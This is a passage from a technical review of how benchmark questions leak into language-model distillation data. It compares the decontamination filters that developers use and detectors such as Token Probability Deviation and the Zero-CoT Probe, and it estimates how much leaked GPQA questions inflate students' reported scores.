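A substring check compares characters instead of words. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 looked for shared stretches of 50 characters. Without spaces and punctuation, the gas question has 95 characters, but its longest stretch without a changed number has only 32, so this check also misses the version with new numbers. The whole ATP question has 44 characters, which is shorter than the 50-character stretch.

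Edit similarity measures how much of two texts matches, in order, even when there are differences in between. A common version is

S = 2M / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two texts and M is the number of words in their matching stretches. The version with new numbers keeps 19 of the 22 words, so S = 38/44, or 0.86. Edit similarity is the only one of these checks that finds it easily.

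The results for the whole example, with the trace at 1,641 words, are:

| Text in the distillation set | Shared 13-grams (of 10) | 50-character match | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 10 | yes | 1.00 |
| New numbers | 0 | no | 0.86 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | no | 0.19 |
| Trace that repeats the question verbatim | 10 | yes | 0.03 |
| Trace that restates it loosely | 0 | no | 0.02 |
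| Different question, about pressure | 3 | yes | 0.88 |

The last row shows that strict filtering can remove legitimate questions. The question about pressure scores higher on edit similarity than the copy with new numbers, so any threshold that removes the copy also removes this legitimate question. The 13-gram and substring checks do worse, since they flag the legitimate question and miss the copy.

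Edit similarity also takes more compute, because it compares texts in pairs. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and a distillation set of 59,000 records make 11.7 million pairs. Developers therefore tend to pick out candidates with a check that takes less compute, then calculate edit similarity only for those.

### A question hidden in a long trace

The fourth row of the table shows that a long trace can contain the whole question word for word and still have an edit similarity close to zero, because the measure divides by the combined length of the two texts. Jaccard similarity has the same weakness, because it divides the number of n-grams the two texts share by the number of distinct n-grams across both.

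Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a filter of this kind in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*. They took two collections of problems with worked traces, built with the recipes of two open distillation projects, s1 (59,000 problems) and OpenThoughts (114,000). They dropped any sample whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a test question exceeded 0.05, which removed about 1.8% of the data. Their models looked up the traces while answering and did not train on them, but a leak would matter in either case.

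A threshold of 0.05 sounds strict, and it is when both texts are short. If a test question of q words appears verbatim in a trace of L words, and no run occurs twice, the similarity is

J = (q − 12) / (L − 12)

The traces in the smaller collection average 1,641 words. If a trace of that length repeated a 40-word question in full, the ratio would be 28/1,629, or 0.017, and the filter would keep the trace. A question would need at least 94 words to exceed the threshold in this collection and at least 186 in the larger one, where traces average 3,478 words.

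This matters less for the filter itself if it compared test questions only with the collection's questions. But Arabzadeh and colleagues also checked the traces directly and report that no pair exceeded 0.05 for GPQA Diamond or their other benchmarks. That result is weak evidence that the traces contain no test questions, because a leaked question of ordinary length would rarely have reached the threshold.

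A developer can fix this by dividing by the length of the test item alone, which gives the share of the item's n-grams that appear anywhere in the trace. That share is 10 out of 10 for the trace that repeats the gas question verbatim, however long the trace is. Splitting traces into sentences also works. The loose restatement scores 0.02 as part of a full trace and 0.80 as a sentence on its own.

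What a check catches also depends on which parts of a record the developer searches, and when. A teacher that was trained on a test question may reproduce the original wording in its trace when given a reworded version. A developer who filters only the questions, before sampling traces, will miss this. The answer field is nearly useless for matching, since "B" or "3 litres" could belong to thousands of questions.

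### Searching by meaning

An embedding search can find copies that share no wording. The developer runs every test item and every training text through an embedding model, then ranks the training texts by cosine similarity, which is highest when two of the resulting lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data in two days on eight H100 graphics processors. This would cost less than $800 at $2 an hour per processor, the price that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) assume for their own training in *Olmo 3*. Distillation sets are much smaller. The 59,000 traces that Arabzadeh and colleagues used amount to roughly 0.6 gigabytes, which the same processors could embed in under ten minutes, so cost is no reason to skip this check.

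Similarity scores are hard to interpret. For two sets of programming tasks, Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often a close match was a real duplicate. Under 1% were duplicates when the similarity was below about 0.35. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. A developer who deletes everything above 0.8 will therefore remove some text that isn't a duplicate and keep many duplicates with lower scores. In the gas example, the paraphrase would probably rank near the top, but so would the question about pressure, because both concern the volume of a gas.

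Checking only the closest match can also miss duplicates. For 28.4% of test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, the closest training text was a semantic duplicate. When the researchers checked the 100 closest texts in each training dataset, they found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems.

Long traces are also a problem here, because one list of numbers has to represent the whole text. The usual solution is to split the trace into pieces and embed each one, but very short pieces may be discarded. Spiesberger and colleagues discarded any chunk of fewer than 50 tokens, and the gas question on its own is shorter than that.

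Arabzadeh and colleagues found that many of their traces remained close in meaning to the test questions after the 13-gram filter. They regard this as expected because they had selected those traces for relevance to the questions. That explanation is reasonable, but similarity alone can't distinguish a relevant trace from a reworded copy of the question, so someone has to read the traces alongside the questions.

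### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can do that reading. In Spiesberger and colleagues' pipeline, an embedding search found up to 100 candidates per test item in each training dataset. Gemini 3 Flash then compared each candidate with the test item and gave the pair a label such as "equivalent" (the same task in other words), "subset" (the test item is a special case of the training item) or "unrelated". The larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

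The embedding search keeps the cost down. Arabzadeh and colleagues used a small Gemini model to read and rewrite their traces, at $0.075 per million input tokens and about 2,500 tokens for each trace with its prompt. At that rate, reading all 11.7 million pairs for GPQA Diamond would cost over $2,000, and reading only the 100 closest traces for each question would cost about $4. A stronger judge that reasons before it answers would cost considerably more.

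Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs. It missed 30.4% of the "subset" pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP, and it wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of pairs in any non-duplicate category.

The second pass is worth running because real duplicates are so rare that a judge with a 5.5% error rate would report mostly false matches. If 20 of the 19,800 closest pairs for GPQA Diamond were duplicates, a judge that wrongly flagged 5.5% of the others would report almost 1,100 false matches alongside the 20 real ones.

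The judge's instructions also affect the result. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues told the judge to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions. It labelled an MBPP task, to compute the volume of a sphere, as equivalent to a short C-style function in the training data. The function multiplies by (4/3), which C rounds down to 1, so its volumes are a quarter too small. The task is the same, but a student that learned from this function would learn a wrong solution.

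Whether the judge should count the gas question with new numbers as a duplicate also depends on the definition in its prompt. Spiesberger and colleagues would count it as one, but Lan and colleagues would not.

### What developers have done

Spiesberger and colleagues also surveyed the published accounts of nine model releases. Almost all the methods compare only wording. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 10-grams, Qwen2.5-Math's used 13-grams, and Claude Opus 4.5's combined exact and substring matching with 20-grams. Only Gemini 2.5's developers mention a semantic check, and they don't name the method. Many accounts of newer releases either omit decontamination or refer readers to an older report.

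The Olmo 3 developers released their tool, decon, with the training data, so outsiders can check the result. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, decon first searches for 13-gram matches, then examines only the texts that have one. For one set of reinforcement learning experiments, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, Ettinger and colleagues also removed overlap with the data from the model's earlier training stages.

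Verbatim copies of ZebraLogic puzzles got into the training data for Olmo 3 Instruct. A 13-gram check finds such copies easily, so most likely nobody ran one comparing that dataset with ZebraLogic. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the affected stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the copied puzzles probably caused the rise, though reinforcement learning usually also brings some real improvement in reasoning.

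Few distillation papers report what remained in their data after filtering. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) do so in *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs*, for small Qwen and Llama models trained on worked mathematics problems. They searched for exact matches, then for shared 6-grams, and computed edit similarity for the candidates. This procedure would flag the gas question with new numbers, which shares three 6-grams with the original, but would miss the paraphrase. It would also flag the legitimate question about pressure, so someone has to review the matches, as Zhu and colleagues did by hand.

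They found no overlap with GPQA, which is unsurprising for a set of mathematics problems, and none with AIME. They flagged 16 rows with high confidence and 16 possible variants for MATH-500, and 96 rows with high confidence for OlympiadBench, another mathematics test.

The smallest Qwen student improved from 46.8% to 63.4% on MATH-500. The 32 flagged rows would account for 6.4 of those 16.6 points if each matched a different test question and the student went from failing all of them to solving all of them. The real contribution is probably much smaller, unless the leaked items also helped with other questions, as they did on MuSR. The paper's main comparison, between training methods, is more reliable because every method used the same problems. But the check covers only the training text, so it can't show whether the teacher had already seen test questions. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model,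 and a mathematical version of that model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words.

Nguyen and colleagues published the fullest account of a 13-gram check. They flagged 1,077 documents for GPQA, 33,922 for MMLU and more than 300,000 each for the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval. About 90% of the documents flagged for MMLU came from three collections of instructions and worked problems. These collections are the part of the corpus most like a distillation set, which suggests that distillation sets are likely to contain more leaked test items than a web corpus.

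Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the matches had raised their model's scores. They deleted every test question with a matching 13-gram, which removed 169 of MBPP's 500 tasks, and accuracy on the rest stayed at 38%. A model trained without the three collections did as well on MMLU as the original. The researchers conclude that leakage doesn't explain their model's strong results in mathematics and programming.

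This is good evidence that verbatim copies gave little advantage, but weaker evidence about leakage in general, because the 331 remaining MBPP tasks are clean only by the 13-gram standard. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP task in Olmo 3's data. If MixtureVitae is similar, both the deleted and the remaining tasks had such duplicates, and deleting one group would leave the average unchanged even if duplicates had raised all the scores.

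Word-based filters can also miss translated test items. A test question in Arabic shares no 13-gram with its English original, so a filter would have to search for both versions. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic models, describes adapting existing models with a data mixture that was about 38% translated or synthetic Arabic. Those existing models had already learned from around ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, which a check of the new data alone would not cover.

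### How many semantic duplicates do published filters remove?

The most direct test of these filters is also by Spiesberger and colleagues. They took the duplicates that their embedding search and judges had found in Olmo 3's data, applied reproductions of published filters and counted how many pairs each one removed:

| Filter | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character substrings | 6.52 | 0.27 |
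| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash (a fast estimate of Jaccard similarity) with 13-grams | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Code-clone detection | – | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings, similarity of at least 0.8 | – | 0.20 |
| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Code embeddings with a fixed threshold of 0.8 missed nearly everything a more thorough search found, which shows that comparing meaning is not enough by itself.

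The kinds of duplicate explain most of this. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different descriptions and the same algorithm, so comparing their wording could not match them. But 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs, about 176 of 1,150, repeat the test problem almost word for word. All the filters together removed only 125 pairs, so they also missed at least 51 of these near-copies.

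The pairs come from data that Olmo 3's developers had already filtered, so for any benchmark they checked, the easy matches had been removed before the test. The percentages in the table therefore show how little a second filter adds, and the same filters would remove a larger share of the duplicates in raw data.

Both tests also consist of programming tasks. Short exercises such as reversing a string appear all over the web in slightly different forms, whereas experts wrote GPQA's questions to be hard to look up, so accidental duplicates of GPQA questions are probably rarer. Duplicates that a teacher writes from memory or by rewording would resemble the paraphrases in the MBPP data. Those paraphrases made up 19.3% of the pairs, and the filters removed almost none of the MBPP pairs.

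### Why the simple filters are still worth running

A 13-gram filter takes very little compute and reliably finds long verbatim copies, which inflate scores the most per item. Exact copies of MBPP tasks helped students on those tasks about twice as much as semantic duplicates did. The ZebraLogic error involved verbatim copies, and a routine check would have prevented it. With little extra effort, a developer can improve the filter by including the answer options, matching shorter runs of about eight words, and searching the traces as well as the questions.

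With semantic filters, it is harder to decide how much to delete. Deleting the closest 0.1% of training texts for an MBPP task, for example, would remove three legitimate texts for every two duplicates. A good judge reduces the number of legitimate texts lost. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate their judges, and about 97% of the pairs these models flag are duplicates according to the judges' labels. They suggest that such a small open model could replace fixed similarity thresholds.

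Even with a perfect judge, the developer would still have to define a semantic duplicate. If it is any text that teaches a student how to solve the test item, then every textbook exercise on heating a gas at constant pressure is a duplicate of the gas question. Removing them all would leave the student with no practice in that gas law. When a benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of chemistry, the strictest filter therefore removes some of the material that teaches it.

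## Can leakage be detected from the finished student alone?

Many developers publish a student's weights but not its training data. An outside auditor then cannot search the data for test items, and has to look for signs of leakage in the student's behaviour. The auditor can run the student on the benchmark's questions, but does not have the traces that the teacher wrote. Buying access to the same teacher would help little, because its output varies between samples and developers select and edit the traces.

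### Why the question's own wording reveals little

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most methods assume that a model predicts text better if it has trained on that text. A common measure is perplexity, which for a text of tokens x_1 to x_n is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p_θ( x_i | x_<i ) )

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen item from outside the training data. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

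Zhang and colleagues measured this by training a Qwen2.5-7B student on 800 questions from s1, a set of 1,000 mathematics and science questions with traces from Google's Gemini, and holding back the other 200. Perplexity computed on the question together with the teacher's response had an AUC of 0.972. Perplexity on the question alone had an AUC of 0.444, and six other methods that score the question's text had AUCs between 0.435 and 0.539.

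The difference arises because the training loss covers only the trace and the answer. The student never has to predict the question, so training changes the question's probability very little.

The same problem may affect CoDeC, a method that *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses to look for benchmarks in pretraining data. CoDeC adds examples to the prompt and records whether the model becomes more or less confident about a test item. Examples usually raise confidence on unseen data, but they disrupt recall of memorized data. The benchmark's score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

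An auditor who holds candidate traces can do much better. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) give the student the start of a text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that match the rest. They expect the student to reconstruct a text more easily if it has trained on it. Their method reached an AUC of 0.984 for a student of DeepSeek's R1 and 0.852 for a student of Gemini, compared with 0.551 and 0.698 for the plain loss.

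These figures are weaker evidence about leaked questions than they seem, because the "unseen" texts were the other teacher's traces for the same questions. A student that had only picked up R1's style would also have reconstructed R1's traces more easily. And an auditor who has the candidate traces can search them for test items directly.

### Token Probability Deviation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Token Probability Deviation (TPD), needs only the question, because it scores the text that the student writes in response. The auditor has the student answer the question, always taking the most probable next token, and records the probability of each token it writes. For token i, the deviation is

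d_i = max( 0, τ − p_θ( y_i | y_<i, q ) )

and the question's score is

S(q) = (1/E) Σ_i d_i^α, with i running from 1 to M.

Zhang and colleagues set M = 300, τ = 1 and α = 0.6. E is the number of those 300 tokens whose probability is below τ, which is nearly all of them when τ = 1. A low score suggests that the question was in the training set.

The idea is that training on the same record several times teaches a student one particular way to begin its response to that record's question, so it writes the opening with near certainty, whereas on a new question it has several plausible ways to begin. The difference fades as the response goes on and was minor between tokens 700 and 1,000, probably because by then the student is mostly continuing its own text.

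Suppose that 270 of the 300 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other 30 have 0.5. Each token at 0.99 contributes 0.01^0.6 ≈ 0.063 and each token at 0.5 contributes 0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66, so the score is about 0.12. With 60 tokens at 0.5, it would be about 0.18. The exponent gives small shortfalls from a probability of 1 more relative weight, so a token at 0.99 counts about a tenth as much as one at 0.5, instead of a fiftieth without the exponent.

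Zhang and colleagues tested TPD on students trained on three distillation sets: s1, s1.1 (with traces from R1), and LIMO (817 mathematics problems with traces from QwQ-32B and other models). The catch rate below is the share of training questions that TPD flags at a 1% false positive rate.

| Student | s1: AUC | s1: catch rate (%) | LIMO: AUC | LIMO: catch rate (%) | s1.1: AUC | s1.1: catch rate (%) |
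|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.855 | 34.5 | 0.694 | 25.6 | 0.617 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.870 | 37.5 | 0.671 | 22.6 | 0.562 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.918 | 47.0 | 0.728 | 33.5 | 0.649 | 11.0 |

The best Qwen result is an AUC of 0.918, with 47% of the training questions detected. Detection reached AUCs of 0.927 to 0.953 on s1 for students built on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.

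The 47% catch rate is probably optimistic. Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of the exponent α on this same student, and without that exponent the catch rate was 32%. The 1% false positive rate is based on only two of the 200 unseen questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

A bigger limitation is that TPD needs heavy repetition of the training data. The AUC for the 7B student of s1 was 0.855 after five passes through the data, 0.753 after four and 0.579 after three. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples from a larger mathematics set, the AUC was 0.665. With paraphrased questions, it was between 0.615 and 0.692. The AUC also fell from s1 to LIMO to s1.1 as the average trace grew from about 5,000 tokens to 10,000, although their teachers differ too. If a student were trained on a leaked question two or three times among 100,000 others, TPD would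 probably do little better than guessing.

### How many flags would be false?

A catch rate of 47% with 1% false positives sounds reliable, but the value of a flag also depends on how many questions leaked. If a share π of the questions leaked, t is the catch rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

π·t / ( π·t + (1 − π)·f )

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 questions, of which 100 leaked. The detector correctly flags about 47 of the leaked questions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, or 9, so about 84% of its flags are correct. If only 10 questions leaked, it correctly flags about 5 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

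The table also includes the weaker result for s1.1 and a case study in which Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall accuracy. At that threshold, TPD identified 81.5% of the training questions, with 9.5% false positives.

| Catch rate and false positive rate | Leaked, of 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Correct flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% and 1% (s1, 32B) | 100 | 47 | 9 | 84 |
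| 47% and 1% (s1, 32B) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 11% and 1% (s1.1, 32B) | 100 | 11 | 9 | 55 |
| 11% and 1% (s1.1, 32B) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 81.5% and 9.5% (case study) | 100 | 82 | 86 | 49 |
| 81.5% and 9.5% (case study) | 10 | 8 | 94 | 8 |

Someone also has to choose the threshold. In the case study, Zhang and colleagues chose it using 50 questions they knew were in the training set and 50 they knew were not. An outsider seldom has two such sets.

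### Pooling weak evidence over a whole benchmark

An auditor can look for evidence that a benchmark leaked without identifying the leaked questions. If 20 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions had leaked, a detector that catches 47% of leaked questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 11 questions, compared with about 2 if none had leaked. A total near 11 would therefore suggest leakage, even though some individual flags would be wrong.

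Averaging the scores uses more of the evidence than counting flags. If the scores of leaked and clean questions are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of A separates their means by d = √2·Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average scores of n leaked questions and n clean ones then differ by d·√(n/2) standard errors. Even with TPD's worst result, an AUC of 0.562, the difference would be 2.2 standard errors if all 198 Diamond questions had leaked. If only a tenth of them had, it would shrink to about 0.2 standard errors.

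Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, showed that pooling evidence across questions can be powerful on a related problem, detecting whether a student learned from a particular teacher. They trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's text. The AUC was at most 0.67 for single questions, but combining the evidence from 500 questions separated the two groups of models completely.

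The test needs access to the teacher and a list of questions that the suspect model trained on. The comparison models never trained on anyone's reasoning, so the test may partly detect training on reasoning text in general. It cannot show that benchmark items leaked, though an auditor could use it to identify which teacher's contamination to worry about.

Pooling requires clean questions for comparison, and these are hard to find. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) argues that if nothing had leaked, someone who read only the questions should be unable to tell the suspect set from the clean one. Comparisons between older and newer texts fail this requirement because topics and style change over time. Braun cites earlier work in which a classifier that never consulted the model separated "seen" from "unseen" texts well on several widely used tests of membership inference. Most benchmarks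 have no matching clean set, so an auditor who compared GPQA with newly written chemistry questions might detect only that different people wrote them.

### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

The Zero-CoT Probe of Lan and colleagues avoids this difficulty by making the clean questions from the benchmark's own. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) It works as follows:

1. For each question, a language model writes a version with new wording and new numbers that needs the same steps. Two other models check it, and the researchers keep it only if both approve.
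2. The auditor makes the student answer both versions at once, without reasoning. With an open model, the auditor can write the words that introduce the final answer and let the student complete them.
3. The auditor compares the two scores. A student that does better on the originals has probably memorized some answers.

In the invented gas question, 2 litres at 300 kelvin expand to 3 litres at 450 kelvin. An altered version might heat 5 litres from 250 to 400 kelvin, which gives 8 litres. A student that can do the calculation without writing out the steps will answer both correctly, while one that has only linked the original question to "3 litres" will get only the original right.

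Removing the reasoning is essential because full reasoning can hide leakage. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, but with full reasoning it scored 95.8% on those questions and 96.2% on the altered versions.

To test the probe, Lan and colleagues used two models whose developers say that they trained on the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. GSM1K, which came out after both models' training data ended, served as a clean benchmark. They also paraphrased the questions while keeping the numbers, to see whether a match would survive rewording. Accuracy without reasoning was:

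| Model and questions | Altered (%) | Original (%) | Paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (in training data) | 21.7 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (in training data) | 20.4 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (in training data) | 31.3 | 49.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (clean) | 18.3 | 16.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (clean) | 22.2 | 23.3 | – |

The models scored 8 to 18 points higher on the original questions they had trained on, and still scored 6 to 12 points higher on paraphrases. On the clean benchmark, the differences were small and went in both directions.

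In their closest approximation to leaked distillation, Lan and colleagues took 2,650 numerical questions in physics, chemistry, business and finance, and trained Qwen3-8B on six paraphrases of each question in one half, with worked solutions. The probe clearly flagged the leaked half and found nothing significant in the other. It also flagged a model trained on a mix of paraphrases and versions with changed numbers, as a teacher's practice questions might be.

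They report the outcome as a "Contamination Confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For a significance level p below about 0.37, it is

C = B / (B + 1), where B = 1 / ( −e·p·ln p )

B is the largest factor by which the result could favour contamination over its absence. C is the resulting upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, C is 0.71. If the auditor had thought contamination only 10% likely, the same result would raise that probability to at most 21%.

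The probe has so far been limited to questions with numbers that can be changed. This leaves out many science and security questions, such as which reagent reduces a ketone or which configuration error exposes a server. Lan and colleagues point out that any comparison set of equal difficulty would work, but making one for these questions requires more than changing numbers.

Leakage is also harder to detect on small benchmarks. On a heavily contaminated model, the probe needed 200 to 500 questions to give a clear result from right and wrong answers alone. It needed only 50 to 100 when it used the probabilities that the student assigns to the correct answers, which an auditor can read from an open model. These figures assume that every question leaked. If only a tenth had leaked, the accuracy gap would fall from about 10 points to about 1, which is less than one standard error even with 1,000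 questions.

Lan and colleagues count a student as clean if it does as well on the altered questions as on the originals, on the grounds that it has learned to solve the problem. This follows from their definition of contamination, which excludes questions with new numbers. The probe can therefore miss shallow generalization, because a student that had learned only the template behind a benchmark would pass.

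### What happens after further training

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten other detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They fine-tuned small models on responses from a stronger reasoning model, with and without half the questions from six benchmarks in the training data. One benchmark was GPQA, so they directly measured how much leaked science questions inflate scores.

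| Student | GPQA: before training (%) | GPQA: clean data (%) | GPQA: with leak (%) | Six-test average: clean data (%) | Six-test average: with leak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 40.3 | 49.6 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 33.3 | 40.7 |

The Qwen student gained 17.4 points on GPQA, of which 8.1 came from clean distillation and 9.2 from the leak. For Llama, clean distillation added 9.6 points and the leak added 3.6. Under the earlier extrapolation from MBPP, copies of all the questions would add 16.6 points, so copies of half would add 8.3. The leak's effect on Qwen was close to that figure, and its effect on Llama was less than half of it. On average over the six tests, the leak added 8.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama.

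Several detectors could identify the leak right after distillation. The best, which compares the student with a reference model, had an average AUC of 0.89 on the Qwen student, and a simple likelihood measure had 0.75. Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues did so with clean questions, these AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.61, and most detectors got even worse with more of this training.

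The contaminated student's scores remained inflated after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare this student with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean student that also had reinforcement learning, it scores 5.0 points higher on average and 4.3 points higher on GPQA.

Detection was even less accurate for models that could already reason at length before they were trained on leaked data, including three students of R1. Their average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points, but without a clean control it is impossible to tell how much of that was inflation. The best detector's average AUC was 0.59. The models had become about as confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks as on the leaked ones, so comparing the two showed almost no difference. This resembles the MuSR result, in which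 training on half of the mysteries raised accuracy just as much on the other half.

The ten detectors did not include TPD or the Zero-CoT Probe. Like those detectors, TPD relies on greater confidence about seen questions, so it probably shares their weakness. The Zero-CoT Probe worked on models that had gone through reinforcement learning, but that training was part of the simulated contamination, so the result doesn't show how the probe performs after a long stage of reinforcement learning on unrelated questions.

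Questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning stage. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for this case, based on the observation that such training narrows a model to a few ways of reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on distilled students, its AUC was between 0.404 and 0.504, where 0.5 is chance, so a detector that suits one stage of training can be useless for another.

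### What a negative result is worth

A negative result multiplies the odds that a question leaked by (1 − t)/(1 − f), where t is the catch rate and f is the false positive rate. With TPD's best figures, that is 0.53/0.99, or 0.54, so a question that was 10% likely to have leaked becomes 5.6% likely. With the figures for the 32B student of s1.1, it becomes 9.1% likely. A detector that does no better than guessing leaves the probability at 10%.

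Tests of whole benchmarks can also miss leaks. Braun looked for traces of contamination in models' internal activations and found none, even in models that earlier researchers had contaminated on purpose. One result seemed significant at first (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for all the sources of variation.

The Zero-CoT Probe tested Qwen2.5-Math on original and altered MATH-500 problems. The model had almost certainly seen the originals, given how many it could complete. It answered 34.0% of the originals and 32.4% of the altered versions correctly, a Contamination Confidence of only 0.52, so an auditor who could see only the answers would have cleared it. Contamination Confidence was above 0.998 when calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answers.

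A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected a leak of the size being investigated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that audits record what access the auditor had, what data was used to calibrate the detector and how often it raises false alarms. The auditor should also measure how often the test detects real leaks, by planting a known leak in a comparison student, giving that student the same later training and then running the test on it. If the test misses a planted leak that adds five points to the comparison student's benchmark score, a negative result cannot rule out five points of inflation in the real student's score.

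Running the probe on the starting model also helps. Lan and colleagues found signs of MATH-500 in Qwen3, so a student built on that model could fail the probe even if its distillation data were clean. Only a stronger signal in the student than in the starting model points to distillation, and even then the probe cannot show whether the answers came from copied questions or from the teacher's memory.

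## How far can gains on science multiple-choice tests be trusted?

Developers who train students on a teacher's reasoning traces have reported gains on GPQA Diamond from a few points to almost 30. The largest gains date from early 2025, when teachers that reason at length were new. That January, DeepSeek released its students of R1, trained on about 800,000 examples, which it did not release. In the same month, *s1* (2025) presented a student trained on just 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

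*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes models that NVIDIA distilled from R1. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) merges three science collections into a set of 1.25 million questions, with solutions that DeepSeek-V3 wrote or revised. Two releases from 2026 represent current practice. For *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote the questions and a large Qwen3 model wrote the traces. Zhu, Xie and colleagues also tested their small student models for mathematics on GPQA.

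| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Questions | Check against GPQA | GPQA Diamond (%) | Gain ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | R1 | about 800,000 | unpublished | 10-grams | 25.3 → 49.0 | 23.7 ± 4.7 |
| R1-Distill Llama 70B | R1 | about 800,000 | unpublished | 10-grams | 50.5 → 65.2 | 14.7 ± 4.9 |
| s1, 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | mostly mathematics | 8-grams | 49.0 → 56.6 | 7.6 ± 5.0 |
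| Llama-Nemotron Nano, 8B | R1 | 708,920 in science, plus mathematics and code | real and synthetic | embedding search and model judge | 25.3 → 53.5 | 28.2 ± 4.7 |
| MegaScience, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.25 million | textbooks, web, synthetic | embedding search and model judge | 31.3 → 36.4 | 5.1 ± 4.7 |
| CHIMERA, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B | 9,225 | written by GPT-5 | 8- and 13-grams | 65.8 → 70.1 | 4.3 ± 1.7 |
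| Hybrid Policy Distillation, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | – | mathematics | 6-grams and edit similarity | 23.0 → 28.1 | 5.1 ± 4.4 |

Some of these are not true before-and-after comparisons, because the smaller R1 student and the MegaScience student started from base models, while their "before" scores come from the official instruction-tuned versions of those models.

Most of the standard errors are for unpaired comparisons. The one for CHIMERA comes from the published 95% interval for the gain (0.6 to 7.1 points), based on ten answers per question. Recent releases commonly average several answers per question on GPQA, such as the eight in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), but use only one on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions.

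Training can also lower a student model's score. Zhu, Feng and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B model on OpenThoughts-114K, a 2025 set of R1 traces, and its GPQA score fell from 65.8% to 41.9%. Fan and colleagues trained nine models on MegaScience, and only four scored higher on GPQA than the official versions. The differences ranged from a 15.2-point drop to a 9.1-point gain.

### How developers made the science questions

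NVIDIA's science set is in the same format as the tests. Bercovich and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write multiple-choice questions for a given topic, subtopic and difficulty, checked the format, and then had Qwen2.5 write variations. They combined these with real questions. R1 wrote several traces per question, and they used its most frequent answer as the key for questions that came without one. They don't report basing new questions on GPQA questions.

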